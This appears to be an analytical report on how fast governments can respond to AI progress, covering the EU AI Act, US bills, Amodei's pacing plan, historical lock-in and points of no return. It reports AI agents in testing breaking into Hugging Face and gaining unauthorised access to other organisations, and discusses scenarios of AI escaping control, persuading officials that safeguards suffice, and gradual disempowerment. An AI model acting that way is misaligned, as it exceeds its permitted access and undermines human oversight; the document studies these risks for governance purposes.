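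A bill can also go out of date before it passes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as covering only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then after two years a developer would need only a ninth as much computation to match a model trained at that threshold. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2028 with the same threshold, the law would not cover developers of models as capable as some that it would cover today.

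### A response timed from an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start to 9 July. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

The EU's AI Office got its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August.) In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said publicly that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing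 Euronews, adds that the requests concerned these incidents and the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By mid-October, more than three months after the incident began, the office had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

The office went from the incident to formal questions in under seven weeks, which is quick for an international regulator, but the timing helped, because a year earlier it would have had no enforcement powers. In the meantime, OpenAI had acted on its own initiative. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and tightened the controls on its research environments.

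Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incident, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. A Commission official has argued that it can still apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The exemption matters beyond this case because self-sustaining feedback in AI research would begin inside companies, with unreleased models. China's 2023 rules have much the same gap.

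### Why activity is not control

Official activity is easy to count. Stanford University's annual AI Index, updated in 2026, tracks how many AI laws countries pass and how often legislators mention AI. American states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to a trade group's count cited by Broadband Breakfast.

Passing 131 laws in a year suggests that lawmakers are not paralyzed, but the count gives a law on fake election videos the same weight as one on the most advanced models. A large count also helps the trade group argue for a single federal standard. Mentions in parliament are evidence of attention, which belongs to the first of the five stages.

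Staffing is a better indicator of how fast governance can respond, since somebody has to read what companies submit. About 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit, according to The Indian Express. By comparison, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026. The EU was also supposed to have a scientific panel in place by August 2025 but didn't appoint its 60 members until June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced their first meeting just as enforcement began.

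From more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, Satariano and Kang concluded that AI had made the gap between policymaking and technology one of the widest ever. Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who had worked on AI policy in government, told them that governments think in years, not weeks or months. Because the interviewees know the process from inside, their testimony is good evidence about where it gets stuck. It is much weaker evidence that the gap is one of the widest ever, since showing that would require measuring the same gap for earlier technologies. A September poll cited by AP, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, is also limited because it measures how worried people are, not how far behind the law is.

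A rule controls a company only if it changes what the company does, and none of these measures tests for that. The AI Office's first requests provide a small test. According to Mondaq, one set went out a year after companies became obliged to publish summaries of their training data, to more than 30 that had not done so. Some may not have been late, because the Act allows two extra years for models released before August 2025. But the obligation alone had not led these companies to publish.

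Companies can also comply without changing much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own separate policy. He doubts that legislators could write requirements for risk reports that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the clearest example of a fast response that cannot be enforced. The heads of six technology companies signed a one-page document promising internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use. Trump called it "morally binding". If response time is counted until someone can enforce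 a measure, it continued after the accord was signed.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei wants developers to slow down instead. In September 2026, he argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown agents attacking targets nobody had given them. He conceded that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

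He had rejected the idea of a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, but he thought this was no longer true. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
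3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's reason for not waiting for legislation: "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly."

Other companies answered within days. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse agent without asking rivals to do the same.

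In Washington, Trump called fears of AI a "hoax" within three days. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given critics there some grounds for this, since he wanted the United States both to slow down and to tighten its controls on chips for China.

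The UN heard competing views on AI governance later that month. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged humanity to govern AI "before it governs us", and that Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. China's ambassador called for cooperation that gives development and security equal weight. Trump rejected any global scheme of control. Yet he and Xi Jinping agreed the same week to keep talking about AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, though they did not agree on safety rules.

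The New Indian Express says that a limit on the pace of AI research would be hard to verify. Any such limit would depend on inspectors inside companies, in China as well as in the United States, because a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions for a similar reason, since other countries could not reliably detect them.

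In their July letter, AI company employees had made a more modest request. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked the US government to help build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support this as insurance. They want the government to take steps now that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

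### Whether the law should keep pace with capability or with use

The comparisons so far have set the law against what AI can do, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that what people do with it matters more. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing new methods, building products and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage is slow because a hospital or a bank has to test a system, reorganise work around it and settle who is liable for its mistakes, and a better model speeds up little of this. If AI causes most of its harm where people use it, regulators have years or decades to adjust, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

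Adoption figures from late 2026 partly support them. The Census Bureau's survey shows that about a quarter of US businesses use AI four years after ChatGPT's release. Gallup found that 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. By this standard, postponing the high-risk rules by 16 months looks tolerable, since few employers or lenders will have handed their decisions over to AI in that time.

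However, adoption varies widely around this average. In computing and publishing, more than 60% of firms use AI, and AI companies are probably the heaviest users. Only a few companies need to adopt AI for it to feed back into AI research, and they face none of a hospital's obstacles. The Hugging Face incident did not depend on outside customers either, because it began in an internal test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to make society more resilient, for instance by strengthening computer security, rather than try to control the technology at its source. The small damage from the incident suggests that existing defences were adequate, but Amodei worries that they might not be against a stronger model a year later. They therefore disagree mainly about whether harm from a few unusually capable systems can grow beyond what the defences can contain, and adoption surveys cannot settle that.

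### The case against hurrying

Acting early also has drawbacks. Amodei explained in June 2026 that Anthropic had not favoured detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Such rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the main dangers. The company instead supported transparency laws, including those of California and New York, and backed mandatory testing only once it considered the risks clear. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* described the public in February as relying on faith in AI companies, but still opposed imposing standards then, citing doubts that policymakers could design good ones.

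The AI Act's history gives these critics some support. Its first draft dealt with uses such as facial recognition and overlooked the models that later dominated the debate. Legislators then set a date for the high-risk rules before companies had the standards they needed to comply. Gabriele Mazzini, one of the Act's lead authors, told The New York Times that the officials' goal was "to pass the law and think about implementation later".

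The same history is also a reason not to wait to legislate. Because the Act existed, legislators could add a ban on sexual deepfakes in less than a year, and the AI Office could send formal questions to OpenAI within weeks of getting its powers. Governments without such a law had to draft one first. A flawed law does some harm until it is fixed, but legislators can usually amend a law faster than they can write a new one.

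Some opponents object to giving governments power over AI at all. At the UN, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, said that state control of AI would let governments limit what others may create. He would not be satisfied by a better-designed rule and would worry more if government moved faster. Amodei partly agrees, writing that governments have grave powers and that it is usually best if they don't use them too hastily.

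### Ways to shorten a response

A government can cut most of its response time by completing the slow stages in advance. Suppose the 30 months in the invented case consist of three months for recognition, six for drafting, nine for adoption, nine of waiting for the rule to apply, and three for enforcement. If legislators had already passed the rule and companies had already prepared for it, only the six months of recognition and enforcement would remain. With 12 months of warning, the measure would arrive six months before the threshold instead of 18 months after it. If AI progress doubled in speed and the warning shrank to six months, the measure would still arrive just in time.

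One way to do this is through delegated powers, in which a legislature passes the general rule and lets a regulator fill in or change the details. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, currently 10^25 operations. Parliament and governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. This is far quicker than passing a new law, and it would let the Commission lower the threshold as software becomes more efficient. But delegation only helps if the people given the work can do it in time. The high-risk rules were delayed partly because the standards that legislators had left to others were late.

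A rule can also take effect automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. The 10^25 presumption works this way. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, and no official has to decide anything first. Legislators do not always want such rules. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by a set date at the latest. Parliament and governments replaced this with the fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028, which companies can plan for more easily.

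Amodei proposed in November that legislation include "speed limits" on AI research to prevent fully self-improving AI. An automatic limit would need a reliable trigger. The rule that Ho and colleagues used to detect acceleration gave a false alarm in 38% of simulated records with no acceleration, and a law that so often halted an industry by mistake would not last. The consequences of an alarm could be mild at first, such as extra reporting or a 60-day wait, and could lapse unless a regulator confirmed the alarm.

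Some proposals would slow the response. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from adding their own duties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At the latest pace, the time horizon would double ten times in three years. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that produced the count of state laws, replied that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. Trahan's new version would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand, so states could still act first.

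Recognition can be quicker too. Members of the House have formed a group to assess AI incidents and inform Congress's response, and the American and Chinese governments have their new channel. Neither is likely to help with a gradual change inside a company, like the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR reported 13 months after it began. Permanent evaluators could notice such a change sooner. So far, according to thezvi, AI companies have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. A law that set a speed limit would therefore also have to give someone the right to see the figures, including the kind Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

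## Past technologies and tests for a point of no return

A late rule can still work if people can undo what happened before it. Regulators cut pollution from car exhausts decades after the first polluting cars, but nobody can recall every copy of an AI model's weights once they are published. Economists and historians have long studied why some technologies become hard to give up, and their findings suggest questions to ask about AI.

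### How a technology locks in

The economist Brian Arthur used a model to show that a technology can take over a market largely by chance and then be very hard to dislodge. He set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B. The users arrive in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Both technologies improve with every adopter, for instance because manufacturers gain experience.

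For a user who prefers B, the two are worth

A: a + s × N_A

B: b + s × N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, s is the benefit that each of them adds, and b is larger than a. This user will choose A anyway if

N_A − N_B > (b − a) / s

With a preference (b − a) of 10 and a benefit of 0.5, everyone chooses A once its lead exceeds 20, so the lead keeps growing.

Until then the lead goes up or down by one at random, like a count of heads minus tails. If the same numbers apply to users who prefer A, either technology takes over once it is 21 ahead, which takes 441 adopters on average (21 × 21). Doubling the benefit per adopter to 1 reduces the necessary lead to 11 and the average to 121 adopters, so the period in which the market could still go either way shrinks by almost three-quarters. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can be sure that one technology will win,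 but can't be sure which one.

The model can also be used to calculate the subsidy needed to start reversing A's lead. When A is 30 adopters ahead, a government could persuade the next user who prefers B to choose it with a subsidy of just over 5 (0.5 × 30 − 10). If the government takes 30 months to respond and ten people adopt A each month, the lead grows to 330 and the subsidy has to exceed 155. Arthur warned that subsidies are a clumsy tool here, because a small one achieves nothing and a large one may drive out the dominant technology instead.

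In this version neither technology is better for everyone, so lock-in does no obvious harm. Puffert's *Path Dependence* discusses another of Arthur's examples, in which A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. B would be better for everyone once more than 30 people used it, but each newcomer compares the two as they are now and picks A. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a company that owned B could sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later. That works only if somebody owns B and knows how good it will become. Puffert points out that people choosing between new technologies rarely know this.

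### The keyboard and the coal wagon

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) attributes its success to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and was first taught on that layout. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Changing a machine's keys became cheap, but retraining a typist remained expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard, citing wartime US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

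Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in a 1990 article and again in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy study measured the two groups of typists differently, which favoured Dvorak. By one account, August Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment himself. In a later government study, ten typists needed more than 100 hours of training on Dvorak to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten others who practised on QWERTY.

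Puffert concludes that Liebowitz and Margolis were right that switching would not be worthwhile, but never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won. He cites an estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. The layout was sensible at first, because it separated letters that often occur together and would jam if they sat next to each other inside the machine. Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that, in one book by Mark Twain, letters that are neighbours inside the machine occur together 146 times with QWERTY and would do so 2,358 times with Dvorak. They conclude that QWERTY was no accident and should stop serving as the standard example of lock-in. But their count concerns machines that went out of use long ago, so it explains the layout's origin better than its survival.

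The keyboard is therefore weak evidence that lock-in does serious damage. Britain's small coal wagons, in service until the mid-twentieth century, are stronger evidence. Puffert cites an estimate that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, although another historian has defended the small ones. Larger wagons posed no engineering problem, but too many owners had to switch together. Collieries owned many of the wagons and had a legal right to have them carried at fixed rates, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The switch came only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

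The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power, described a broader kind of inertia that he called technological momentum. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that once a large system is in wide use, engineers have built their skills and careers around it, and it becomes hard to displace. This resembles the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma, but Hughes did not think technology was beyond control. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he gives the example of Victorian England, where nervous small-town councils held up electrification for years.

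### Five tests

These studies suggest five tests of how close a technology is to a point of no return:

1. What would reversal cost? In Arthur's model, the price rises with every new adopter.
2. How many actors would have to agree? Replacing the coal wagons required hundreds of owners to act together.
3. Could someone rebuild the technology after others had abandoned it? If so, giving it up may not last.
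4. Does daily life depend on it?
5. Can those in charge still decide freely, or do rivals, contracts or the technology itself leave them no real choice?

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a spectrum based on how costly and difficult it would be for a disarmed country to rearm. Rearming requires both capacity and intent, and Ritchie accepts that a sufficiently determined state could probably always do it. The same is true of disarming. Past a point of no return, reversal is usually still physically possible, but nobody is willing to do what it would take.

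The next table applies the tests to three technologies that people did give up.

| Test | CFCs | Leaded petrol | South Africa's nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reversal | Moderate, once substitutes existed | Low for new cars | Low |
| Who had to agree | Nearly every government | Each country separately | One government |
| Ease of rebuilding | Easy | Easy | Difficult, but possible |
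| Dependence | On refrigeration, not on CFCs | On cars, not on lead | None |
| Freedom to decide | Considerable, despite industry opposition | Considerable, despite industry opposition | Nearly complete |

### CFCs and leaded petrol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first aimed only to halve the use of CFCs. Governments tightened it repeatedly, and richer countries stopped producing CFCs for nearly all purposes by 1996, 22 years after the first warning,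 while developing countries had until 2010 to do the same.

Every country eventually joined, partly because the treaty reversed the feedback in Arthur's model. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so each new member left outsiders with fewer customers. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the substitutes.

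Anyone with a modest chemical plant can still make CFCs, and after 2012 some factories in eastern China did so illegally. Scientists who routinely measure these gases in the air noticed the emissions and reported them in 2018, and they soon fell. A ban can therefore hold even when the banned technology is easy to rebuild, if violations are easily detected.

Leaded petrol took much longer to phase out. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. Several workers died making the additive the following year, and in 1925 public health experts warned against spreading lead through the streets, but sales continued for decades. That changed in the 1970s, when American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits. Lead ruins converters, so each new car that had one increased demand for unleaded petrol, which regulators had already required large filling stations to stock.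 Owners of old cars could keep buying leaded petrol while the market shifted, so regulators did not have to persuade them to switch.

Countries didn't need a treaty to act, because one that banned leaded petrol protected its own people whatever its neighbours did. But without a treaty, the last countries were under no pressure to hurry. Algeria stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021, 98 years after the first sales.

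In both cases people depended on what the product did, and a substitute could do the same job. But giving up the product did not undo its effects. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until around 2066. Nobody can reverse the harm that lead did to children who breathed it in the 1960s. Even a technology that can be completely withdrawn can do permanent damage while governments decide what to do.

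### Whether anyone could uninvent the bomb

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons. Its government decided at the end of the 1980s to give them up, dismantled them within about two years, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and publicly disclosed the programme in 1993. No other country has built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. A few people could make the decision because the programme was small and secret, the wars on the country's borders were ending, and no civilian depended on the weapons.

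MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that people could, in an important sense, uninvent the bomb, which critics of disarmament often say is impossible. Building a weapon takes tacit knowledge, which designers cannot fully write down. If a generation of designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work.

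The early history of the atomic bomb supports this. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in 1945. Soviet physicists were excellent, had Stalin's full support, and set out to copy the design. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the bomb, partly because they had to produce the plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

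MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a determined group willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Uninvention would therefore give a country warning time rather than permanent safety. If a rival needed four years to rearm and the country needed 30 months to respond, it would have 18 months to spare, provided the rearmament was detected at the start. Detection that early is a reasonable hope for nuclear weapons, since American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, covert programme.

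The three cases show that people can reverse entrenched technologies, but they are all successes, so they are little evidence of how often such reversals happen. Fossil fuels do worse on most of the tests. Daily life depends on them, thousands of companies and nearly every government would have to act, and substitutes are replacing them only gradually after more than thirty years of climate treaties.

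### Applying the tests to AI

These tests give different results for AI depending on what people want to reverse. Halting a training run is much easier than taking AI out of the economy.

A halt in itself does a developer little harm, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can later continue from the last one. The main risk is falling behind rivals who keep going. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a company that paused alone for six months would return to find its rivals' models handling tasks about three times as long as when it stopped. If every company paused together, none would fall behind, so how much a company loses by pausing depends mostly on how many others join.

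The number of actors who would have to agree is small by historical standards. A handful of companies train the most capable models. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. The governments of a few countries could cut off most of the supply of new chips, but existing chips would keep working. If a quarter of the world's AI chips wore out every year without replacement while software efficiency kept tripling, the remaining chips could still do 2.25 times as much AI work each year as the year before. Software progress would probably slow too, because researchers need chips for experiments, but a chip embargo would take years to have its full effect.

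Enforcing an agreement would also be harder than for CFCs, because nobody can detect a training run by sampling the air.

AI does worst on the third test. The Soviet physicists had a description of the bomb but still had to learn how to build it, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights gets the finished model. Running it takes suitable chips and some ordinary technical skill. Nobody can recall the copies, so published weights set a minimum level of AI capability that remains available, and each stronger release raises it.

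Training a leading model from scratch is closer to bomb-making. It takes experience that researchers pick up by working together, and some of that would fade if the work stopped for a generation. This protection could disappear if AI learned to do the research itself, because the skill of building a better model would be part of the weights and anyone who copied them would get it too.

Dependence is still limited in most places. Only 16% of US employees use AI at work every day, and Italy managed without ChatGPT during the block in 2023. But a worker who uses AI daily and could go back to the old method in an afternoon depends on it less than one who uses it once a month for something nobody else in the office can do any more. Many of the programmers in METR's second trial already had tasks they would not risk doing without AI. AI companies are probably the most dependent, since models already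 write most of their code, and these companies would have to carry out a slowdown.

Whether those in charge can still decide freely depends on who they are. A company can pause one of its own training runs, as OpenAI did with its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after the Hugging Face incident, but no company or government can yet stop all runs. The employees who signed the July letter thought the tools for doing so did not exist. Some of the people who would have to agree, including Zuckerberg and Trump, also oppose a slowdown.

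By these tests, AI development as a whole has not passed a point of no return as of late 2026, because a few companies and governments could still halt it and bear the losses. The abilities of models whose weights are already public have passed one. The history of CFCs also suggests that a substitute would make a halt easier. People who rely on AI for coding or translation don't need the most capable system anyone could build, so they could give up a dangerous model if a safer one did the same work.

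### Whether economic growth would give a warning

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), argues against relying on economic statistics to warn of a point of no return. Some people expect such a warning because AI powerful enough to escape human control should first make the economy grow much faster. Kokotajlo defines the AI-induced point of no return as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk", though he expects the loss to be gradual. The point of no return could come well before any visible disaster, for instance when a company finishes training a dangerous system or deploys it.

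He starts by observing that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI, each with its own delay. Suppose AI that can transform the economy arrives today but takes five years to spread through factories and offices. AI that can cause a point of no return arrives two years later and takes six months to cause it. The point of no return then comes after 30 months and the faster growth after 60, even though the economically useful AI came first.

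Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the delay before a point of no return could be shorter. Transforming the economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, while political and military changes can be quick. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. And an AI with bad aims might only have to persuade powerful people that the existing safeguards were good enough, which many of them would already believe.

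Kokotajlo also points to European colonial expansion. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. He thinks other societies had lost the ability to change the outcome long before then. The precedent is debatable, because in 1700 the Mughal and Qing empires were still among the most powerful states in the world and Britain's conquest of India had not begun. Kokotajlo himself advises against relying heavily on it and says he takes seriously an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

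Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up before a point of no return. Companies can develop and release AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so a model could boost the economy in the months before a much better one replaces it. Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some of the useful ones should come first. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up the whole economy might require automating about 30% of the tasks people do, and by then AI could probably also do whatever a point of no return requires.

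Economic history gives him some support. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett quotes a textbook finding that major technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first, while businesses pay to reorganise. If so, the economy could be slow even just before a technology transformed it.

None of this shows whether a point of no return will come before noticeably faster economic growth, and Kokotajlo does not say that it does. He concludes that the two are only loosely linked, and his argument for that is strong. By "noticeably faster" he means at least 9% a year, which would double the world economy in about eight years. Growth that fast would be a clear sign that something had changed, but its absence is poor evidence of safety. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better indicator, since investors try to anticipate profits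 that don't yet appear in the growth figures.

### Losing control without a date

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a loss of control that would not require hostile AI or a decisive moment. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Unhappy people can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work people do now more cheaply, institutions could carry on without people's cooperation and would have less reason to serve them.

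Changes in one area would also weaken resistance in others. For example, companies that earned more from AI could spend more on shaping the law, and a government that relied on taxes from those companies would have less need to please voters. Each step could look sensible to whoever took it. A firm that refused to replace its managers with better and cheaper AI might lose its customers to one that did.

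One objection is that people would still own the AI systems and have the vote. If the systems did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask them to watch for this kind of drift and help stop it. How well that would work depends on whether people could act together. An AI adviser might warn every manager in an industry that they were all giving up too much control, and still advise each of them, correctly, that holding back alone would ruin the firm. The coal wagons survived for much the same reason. But governments have often solved such problems by binding everyone at once, as they did with CFCs, so the outcome is not inevitable.

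The argument makes a point of no return harder to date. Suppose that doing without AI would cost a country 1% of its income today, that this cost grows by half every year, and that voters would accept a loss of up to 10%. The country would lose the practical ability to turn back after about 5.7 years. If a response took 30 months, legislators would have to begin within about 3.2 years, when the cost was only 3.6%. But nobody knows in advance what loss voters would accept. The point of no return would come after about four years if their limit were 5% and after more than seven if it were 20%, and no particular change in the technology would mark any of these dates.

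Officials could measure how hard it is becoming to do without AI. A hospital or a tax office could switch off its AI systems for a few days each year and record which work stopped and how long its staff needed to take over.

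## Why thresholds are often recognised late

A yearly switch-off would measure how much people depend on AI, but officials would still have to decide from a few figures whether something important had changed. Such decisions usually come late, even from evaluators like METR that have seen a company's internal records.

At first there is too little data to tell a real change from chance. Even with enough data, people may disagree about what counts as crossing the threshold. Both problems are easy to overlook in hindsight, when it seems that anyone could have seen the change coming. People therefore expect to notice the next threshold in time and don't prepare for a late warning.

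### How long a change takes to show

Detection delay is the time between a change and the moment when the data can distinguish it from chance. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the leading models' score on some index rises by 8 points a year, and then the pace doubles to 16. A new model appears every two months, and scores typically miss the trend by 3 points. An analyst fits a line to the models released since the change and compares its slope with the old one. The typical error in that slope from chance alone is its standard error:

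standard error = s / √(sum of (t − t̄)²)

where s is the scatter of the scores, t is each model's release date in years, and t̄ is the average date.

After six months the analyst has four models, and the standard error is 8 points a year, as large as the change in slope. After a year there are seven models and the standard error has fallen to 3.4, so the new slope is about 2.4 standard errors above the old one, past the usual cut-off of two. In that year, anything that doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon now does, grows tenfold.

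Even a year is optimistic, because chance would still leave the estimated slope short of the cut-off more than a third of the time. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the old slope exactly and knows when the change happened.

| Scatter in points | New model every | New pace in points a year | Detection delay | Growth meanwhile, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 months | 16 | 12 months | 10-fold |
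| 3 | 1 month | 16 | 9 months | 6-fold |
| 1.5 | 2 months | 16 | 8 months | 5-fold |
| 1.5 | 1 month | 16 | 6 months | 3-fold |
| 3 | 2 months | 12 | 18 months | 32-fold |

Less noise and more frequent data both shorten the delay, but neither comes close to removing it. Halving the delay through more frequent data alone would take roughly eight times as many models. Evaluators can reduce the noise by testing each model on more tasks, but some remains because the models themselves differ. A smaller speed-up takes longer to detect, as the last row shows.

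An analyst who accepts more mistakes can recognise a threshold sooner. The rule that Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data was faster than any of these, but it raised many false alarms.

### The official dates of American recessions

Economists have decades of monthly data and still recognise recessions late. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, keeps the accepted dates of recessions. The economy peaked in December 2007 and then shrank, but the committee did not date that peak until NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), more than two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

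The early figures had been misleading. IndustryWeek's *Officially, U.S. in Recession Since December 2007* reports that government data still showed growth of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2008 and 2.8% in the second. Analysts thought tax rebates might have distorted the figures by raising consumer spending. Congress had approved those rebates in response to the slump in February 2008, ten months before the committee dated it, and they probably helped to hide the problem. A voluntary slowdown by AI companies could similarly obscure a trend.

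The committee took only four months to announce the next peak, which came in February 2020, because the pandemic made the economy shrink so fast. Frankel (2020), in *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?*, remarks that "looking out the window" led to the same conclusion as the numbers. Even so, the recession had already ended in April 2020, two months before the committee announced its start. The committee confirmed the end 15 months after it happened, in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021).

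According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee that dates US recessions deliberately waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions. That suits a historical record, where a wrong date is worse than a late one, but a government that has to limit the damage may need to act on weaker evidence.

### When people recognised changes in AI

The next table gives the delay for five changes in AI.

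| Change | When it happened | Who reported it, and when | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster rise in a combined benchmark index | April 2024 | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 20 |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | October 2025 | METR, November 2026 | 13 |
| Faster gains in experimental skill | December 2025 | Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026 | 10 |
| Anthropic's threshold for research speed | Plausibly by mid-July 2026, according to METR | Anthropic, November 2026 | 4 |
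| Drastically faster progress in AI generally | Summer 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 | About 3 |

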